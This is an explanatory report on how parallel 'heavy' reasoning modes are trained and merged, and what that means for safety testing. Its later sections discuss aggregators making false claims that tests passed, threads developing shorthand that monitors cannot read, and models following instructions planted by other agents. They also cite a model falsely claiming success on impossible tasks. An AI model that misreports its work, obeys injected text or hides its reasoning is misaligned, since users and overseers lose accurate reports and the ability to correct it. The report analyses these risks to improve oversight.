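Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, trained models on solutions to a number puzzle that used two search methods. One method follows a single line of moves as far as it goes, and the other explores many lines level by level. For many puzzles, a trained model used one method almost every time, even when the training data contained equal numbers of solutions from each.

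A calculation shows how much this can lower the success rate. Suppose one method solves a puzzle 40% of the time and the other never does. If eight threads are divided equally between the methods, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.6^4$, or about 87%. If the model instead commits to one method per puzzle, using it 95% of the time, and picks the good method for half of the puzzles, the average chance of at least one success falls to about 56%. The model still uses both methods equally often across all puzzles, so a developer who looked only at the totals would miss the problem.

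Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan train a separate model for each method, or one model with a different label at the start of the prompt for each, and then divide the threads among the methods. Separate models raised the share of puzzles solved at least once in 1,024 attempts by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles that suited only one method. On a large set of reasoning problems, a 7-billion-parameter model needed about a quarter as many threads to reach the same coverage. The approach also helped when the researchers added it to reinforcement learning with a pass@k reward, so rewarding groups of threads does not by itself recover all the lost variety.

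Another solution makes a similar choice to Moonshot's about which model to train. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026), Wu, Bai and colleagues train only a planner, which writes a different outline for each thread. A frozen model then writes the solutions, and the planner is trained on whether at least one of them is right. If each thread succeeds 10% of the time, eight independent threads include a correct one on 57% of problems. With ideal coordination, no two threads would succeed on the same problem, and this would rise to 80%.

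In tests on five sets of mathematics problems, a prompted planner raised pass@64 by up to 6.7 points and a trained one by up to 13.4. The trained planner also helped larger models it had not been trained with. These scores count a problem as solved if any thread gets it right, so merging could lose part of the gain. Still, the results weaken the case for end-to-end training, because a developer can get much of the variety by training one planner, without dividing credit among dozens of threads.

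### The bill for one training problem

Suppose a developer trains on threads of 64,000 tokens and merged answers of 16,000, and uses SPIRAL's settings of eight threads per problem, four sets of four threads, and four merged answers per set. For each problem, the system writes 8 × 64,000 = 512,000 tokens of threads and 16 × 16,000 = 256,000 tokens of merged answers. The aggregator also reads 4 × 4 × 64,000 tokens, or about a million, if the system processes each set once and reuses the result. If the system processes the set again for each of its four merged answers, the aggregator reads four times as much, or about 4.1 million tokens.

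The table compares this with kinds of training that use less compute on the same problem. Co-training needs only one set, because the threads' reward does not depend on the merged answers.

| Training | Tokens written | Tokens read, once per set |
|---|---|---|
| Threads only | 512,000 | None |
| Aggregator only, four sets of stored threads | 256,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Co-training with separate rewards, one set | 576,000 | 256,000 |
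| End to end, four sets | 768,000 | 1,024,000 |

End-to-end training generates three times as many tokens as aggregator-only training, but only a third more than co-training. Most of those tokens are in fresh threads, which any method that trains the threads has to generate. A large laboratory could afford the compute if the gain were clear. Because the gain is still in doubt, the developer may prefer to train only the aggregator, using the same number of tokens for three times as many merging exercises.

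The amount the aggregator has to read may be the harder limit. Four full threads come to 256,000 tokens, about the whole context length that Moonshot used when it tested K2.5, which leaves little room for an answer. If each thread passed on only a 2,000-token conclusion, the aggregator could read 16 threads in 32,000 tokens. But the reward would also apply to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens that the aggregator never saw, which makes credit assignment even noisier.

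Training takes even more resources when threads use tools. Zhang estimates the resources for a run by adding up every agent's tokens and tool calls, then multiplies by the number of runs that GRPO compares. At Moonshot's upper limit of 1,500 steps, a group of eight runs would need 12,000 steps for a single problem. Freezing the subagents does not avoid this, because they must still do their work before the orchestrator can receive a reward. Moonshot reduced the resources needed by starting with small subagents and switching to larger ones later.

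Training also takes longer because merging normally starts only when the last thread in a set has finished. If each thread has a 5% chance of running very long, the chance that at least one will is 34% with eight threads and 81% with 32. The developer can give the waiting chips other problems, but the results then come from a slightly older version of the model. Merging only the threads that finish early would favour short ones.

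A simpler remedy is to use shorter threads in training. Wu, Bai and colleagues capped solutions at about 4,000 tokens during training and allowed 10,000 in use. The cap also made the planner's reward more accurate, because a solver with plenty of room can ignore a poor outline and still find the answer, and the planner is then rewarded anyway. However, Moonshot found that models trained under strict length limits often failed to use larger budgets later, so it alternated between limited and unlimited phases. Short training threads could therefore undermine a heavy mode, which is meant to use more computation on hard questions.

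### When no program can check the answer

The calculations so far assume that a program can tell whether the merged answer is right. A program can't do that for an essay, a business plan or medical advice, so the reward has to come from another model. For general-purpose tasks in K2.5's training, Moonshot uses generative reward models, which are language models that grade an answer on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. It uses several sets of criteria to make it harder for the trained model to exploit the quirks of any one set.

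Even random mistakes by the judge make the dilution worse. Suppose a judge assesses the vote of nine threads and is right 80% of the time. The average difference in reward between a right and a wrong thread falls from 0.23 to 0.14, and the developer needs more than three times as many threads to get an equally clear signal.

The judge's consistent mistakes are worse because more samples do not remove them. If the judge prefers long, confident answers, the aggregator learns to write them. End-to-end training also applies this preference to the threads, which may start to supply confident material for the aggregator to use. If the threads and the aggregator have separate weights, training only the aggregator keeps the judge's errors out of the threads, which is a good reason to prefer it when the reward is unreliable.

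Developers can make some open-ended work easier to check. Xu and colleagues trained on research questions whose answers fit in a table, so that a program could compare the entries. They used Gemini to write the answer key, having it answer each question twice and discarding questions on which the two tables agreed on less than 90% of the entries. This filter removes many random errors but, like voting, misses any error that the model repeats.

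A developer could instead limit end-to-end training to mathematics and programming and hope that the skill carries over to other questions. Venkatraman and colleagues found that training a model to merge mathematics solutions also improved its merging of programs. This result is encouraging, but answers to programming problems can also be checked automatically, and the threads were frozen during training, so the study did not test end-to-end training.

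## What the training method changes for safety testing and oversight

A developer can use the reward for a merged answer to discourage bad behaviour as well as wrong answers. The training method therefore affects which faults training can correct. It also affects how much safety tests of the ordinary model show about a heavy mode.

### Which behaviour a penalty reaches

Merging can create an error that no thread contains. Suppose a user asks a heavy mode to repair a program. One thread writes a good repair and reports that it could not run the tests. Another thread writes a different repair, tests it and correctly reports that it passed. The aggregator then returns the first repair with the statement that it passed the tests, although they were never run on it.

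If the developer merges answers with a prompt, training has scored each thread separately, with no error to correct. The developer can rewrite the prompt or filter the output, but training has never penalized the aggregator for attaching a claim to the wrong program. Aggregator-only training and co-training with separate rewards can both add that penalty.

End-to-end training would also apply the penalty to the threads. They might learn to write "the tests passed for the version below", which is harder to separate from the program it describes. The hopeful view of end-to-end training is that the developer can correct every part of a group that behaves badly. But training only the aggregator would provide much of the benefit, and the shared penalty would also fall on two honest threads until averaging over many sets assigned credit correctly.

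None of this happens automatically. Rewarding correct mathematics answers does not teach a heavy mode to report its tests honestly. To teach that, the developer has to include training tasks in which the mode reports on its tests, and use a judge that detects false reports.

### What threads might learn from a shared reward

Threads learn whatever improves the merged answer's score, and this can also be a reason to worry. SPIRAL rewards even wrong threads that help the aggregator, as Hamid and colleagues intend, and the reward does not depend on why they helped. A thread that confidently states something false could therefore be rewarded if the false claim prompts the aggregator to check the point and get it right. Anyone monitoring the threads would then find false statements that training had reinforced, and could not easily tell them from attempts to deceive.

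Threads might also learn to influence the aggregator with wording that signals a correct answer in training but not elsewhere. For example, if threads usually write "checked by substitution" when they are right, the aggregator may learn to favor answers that contain the phrase. On a legal question, a thread might use similar wording without having checked anything, and the aggregator might still favor its answer. Threads are less likely to learn to mislead the aggregator during training if a program reliably checks the merged answer, because they all lose the reward when it is wrong.

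Threads could also become harder for people to read. In a heavy mode trained end to end, only the aggregator has to be able to use a thread's text, so training would not penalize private shorthand. Using one set of weights for both modes and giving each thread the same prompt as an ordinary request would be a partial safeguard. Nothing in the model's input would then distinguish a thread from an ordinary answer, so any shorthand would also appear in ordinary answers, where users would notice it. A developer who uses separate weights or a special prompt for the threads loses this safeguard.

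Hamid and colleagues evaluated SPIRAL on accuracy, variety and token use, but did not test whether its threads became more persuasive or harder to read. Rewarding threads that were wrong but helpful at least did not visibly worsen its single answers to mathematics problems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports related evidence from tests of single agents. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board, where other agents appeared to have left instructions to act improperly, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. So text that seems to come from other agents can strongly influence a model, and the strength of this influence can change greatly from one model to the next. An aggregator reads such text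 all the time, although an argument in a thread for a wrong answer is a subtler influence than an instruction to leak data.

Reasoning can also become harder to read without an aggregator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than its predecessors' and uses unclear phrases more often, though it is still generally understandable. Astra is also better at controlling the form of its reasoning on request. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions such as avoiding certain words 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. A model with this skill might adapt its writing to an aggregator more easily, but these results don't show that any model has done so.

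### OpenAI's rule for Pro and the dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI generally does not repeat its safety tests for Pro. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for Pro's. It tests Pro separately only where it judges that the parallel setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

This practice drew criticism in March 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covered the ordinary model. Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art") that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for biological research and for organising cyberattacks, and that, as far as they could find out, OpenAI had released it without any safety tests.

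They discovered the issue while testing GPT-5.2, when they ran a biology benchmark on the Pro version by mistake. The run cost $6,000 and produced noticeably higher scores than they expected from the ordinary model. They could not check these scores against OpenAI's own because GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous content also covered it. But they complained that outsiders were judging the risks of frontier AI from the scores of a weaker system.

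Readers replied that Pro was probably the ordinary model with software around it that runs several threads and picks the best, and that OpenAI had explained its approach before. For o3-pro, OpenAI had referred users to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same. For GPT-5, it had said that it reran only its biology safety tests in the parallel setting, because parallel computation can raise scores and the ordinary model was already near OpenAI's "High" risk threshold.

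Mahajan and the co-author added a correction accepting that Pro was probably not a separate model and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. They still recommended that a small independent team test such systems soon after release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had similarly argued about o3-pro that a system card is meant to cover the whole system, and that a company should say so if it thinks a full assessment is unnecessary.

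OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the post directly. Its next card of this kind, for GPT-5.5, came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro and included some separate results for Pro. On a set of biochemistry questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. The parallel setting added about five times as much as the new model did, but the total rise was still far below the 30 points that OpenAI had set in advance as the threshold for further investigation.

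Another test covers practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. GPT-5.5 fell short of the 80% expert baseline when OpenAI left out refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%, one question above the baseline on the 60-question test. The margin is tiny, but the result shows that the ordinary model and Pro can fall on opposite sides of a baseline OpenAI uses to judge risk.

The separate Pro results that OpenAI discusses are for biology and cybersecurity, so they measure Pro's capabilities. The deception and sabotage tests described in the card used the ordinary model, although the merging method could matter most in those areas.

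Later changes in OpenAI's testing could weaken the proxy further. According to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use those settings. It ran capability tests at maximum effort. If OpenAI also treats the low-effort safety results as a proxy for pro mode, it is using tests with the least reasoning to predict behaviour with the most. OpenAI had begun to plot performance across levels of reasoning effort in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Adding pro mode to those charts would let readers check the proxy.

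### When the ordinary model is a good stand-in

OpenAI's rule has a reasonable basis. If Pro's threads come from the same weights, with the same prompt and settings as ordinary requests, tests of the ordinary model measure the threads directly, even if OpenAI trained those weights end to end. A second argument, which one of the post's readers attributed to OpenAI, is that attackers can already run the ordinary model many times and merge the results themselves, so it has to be safe against that misuse anyway.

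Neither argument covers the merging itself, and even a simple aggregator can change how often a fault reaches the user. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples. Suppose a heavy mode runs five such threads and each makes the false claim independently. If the aggregator follows the majority, the user gets a false claim about 15% of the time:

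$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.29^k \times 0.71^{5-k} \approx 0.15$$

If the aggregator instead picks any thread that reports success, the figure is $1 - 0.71^5$, or about 82%. The same safety result for the ordinary model could therefore go with a heavy mode that is half as likely to mislead the user or nearly three times as likely. A real aggregator might also detect the false claims, which would lower the risk. The threads might also tend to make false claims on the same tasks, which would bring both figures closer to 29%.

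How much the proxy misses depends on the merging method and how the developer trained it. The table covers only the case where the threads use the ordinary model's weights and prompt.

| Aggregation | What tests of the ordinary model cover | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voting or selection | Every kind of answer the mode can return | How often it returns each kind |
| Prompted synthesis | The threads | How the model treats other threads' text, and faults created by combining them |
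| Synthesis with a trained aggregator | The threads | The same, plus any merging habits that training added |
| End-to-end training | The threads, each read alone | The same, plus signals that matter only to an aggregator |

The proxy is therefore most reliable when answers are merged by vote and least reliable when the system is trained end to end. A test of one thread might detect an odd phrase but not its effect on the aggregator. If the aggregator has separate weights, tests of the ordinary model do not cover it. Filters on the final text still work in every case because they do not depend on how the answer was produced. They are better at catching dangerous instructions than false statements about a test.

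Testing Pro's merged answers for deception would be a smaller undertaking than the tests OpenAI already runs on groups of agents to find the limits of a model's abilities. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra use up to 64 subagents to attack a web browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version without some of the usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

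### What outsiders can measure

The most direct check is to run Pro on existing safety tests through OpenAI's paid interface, as Mahajan and the co-author recommend. The main obstacle is cost. A tester could give Pro impossible programming tasks and count its false claims of success, without knowing how the mode works. The count would show whether the proxy holds for that behaviour, but not why.

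Other tests could reveal something about the merging. If Pro's answers go beyond anything its threads contain, it must be doing more than voting or selecting. Outsiders can't see the threads, but they can sample the ordinary model instead. Suppose Pro solves a hard problem in 80% of attempts, while 64 runs of the ordinary model all fail. If Pro merely picked the best of $n$ such runs, the chance of 64 failures would be at most

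$$(1 - 0.8)^{64/n}$$

For 16 threads, this is 0.16%, so selection would be a very unlikely explanation. For 256 threads, the number Anthropic used in its 2025 benchmark procedure, it is 67%, so the result would show almost nothing. Without knowing the number of threads, a tester would need far more ordinary runs to be sure. Even a clear result would not prove that OpenAI trained the merging, because prompted synthesis can also improve on every thread.

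Testers could also build an imitation of Pro from the ordinary model and a merging prompt. They could match the token budget, since OpenAI reports pro mode's extra tokens in its usage figures. If the imitation performed much worse, Pro might have a specially trained aggregator, a better prompt, or an aggregator that reads the full reasoning, which OpenAI's interface hides. One reader of the post suggested asking each run to include a summary of its reasoning, which would give the imitation's aggregator some of this information. An imitation that matched Pro would not show how OpenAI trained the merging, but safety testers could use it as a cheaper substitute for Pro and read every thread's answer.

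Released weights allow much better experiments. Meituan has published both LongCat's main model and its summary model, so a researcher could give both the same set of threads, including a planted one that argues confidently for a wrong answer. If the summary model chose the planted answer less often than the main model did, its extra training had probably made it harder to sway. The researcher could also vary the planted thread's tone without changing its argument, to test whether confidence alone has an effect. Running two models of that size would take a lot of hardware, and the results would apply to LongCat rather than to Pro or Deep Think.

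Closed products hide their threads, which limits all of these tests. When Pro makes a false claim, outsiders can't tell whether a thread invented it, the aggregator invented it, or the aggregator wrongly combined two true statements. They also can't check whether the threads have become persuasive or unreadable.

Even invited testers get only partial access. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing, and it never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI has more access, because its monitoring system reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools. The company could give outside testers a sample of Pro's threads with the merged answers, which would let them trace a fault to its source without the threads being made public.
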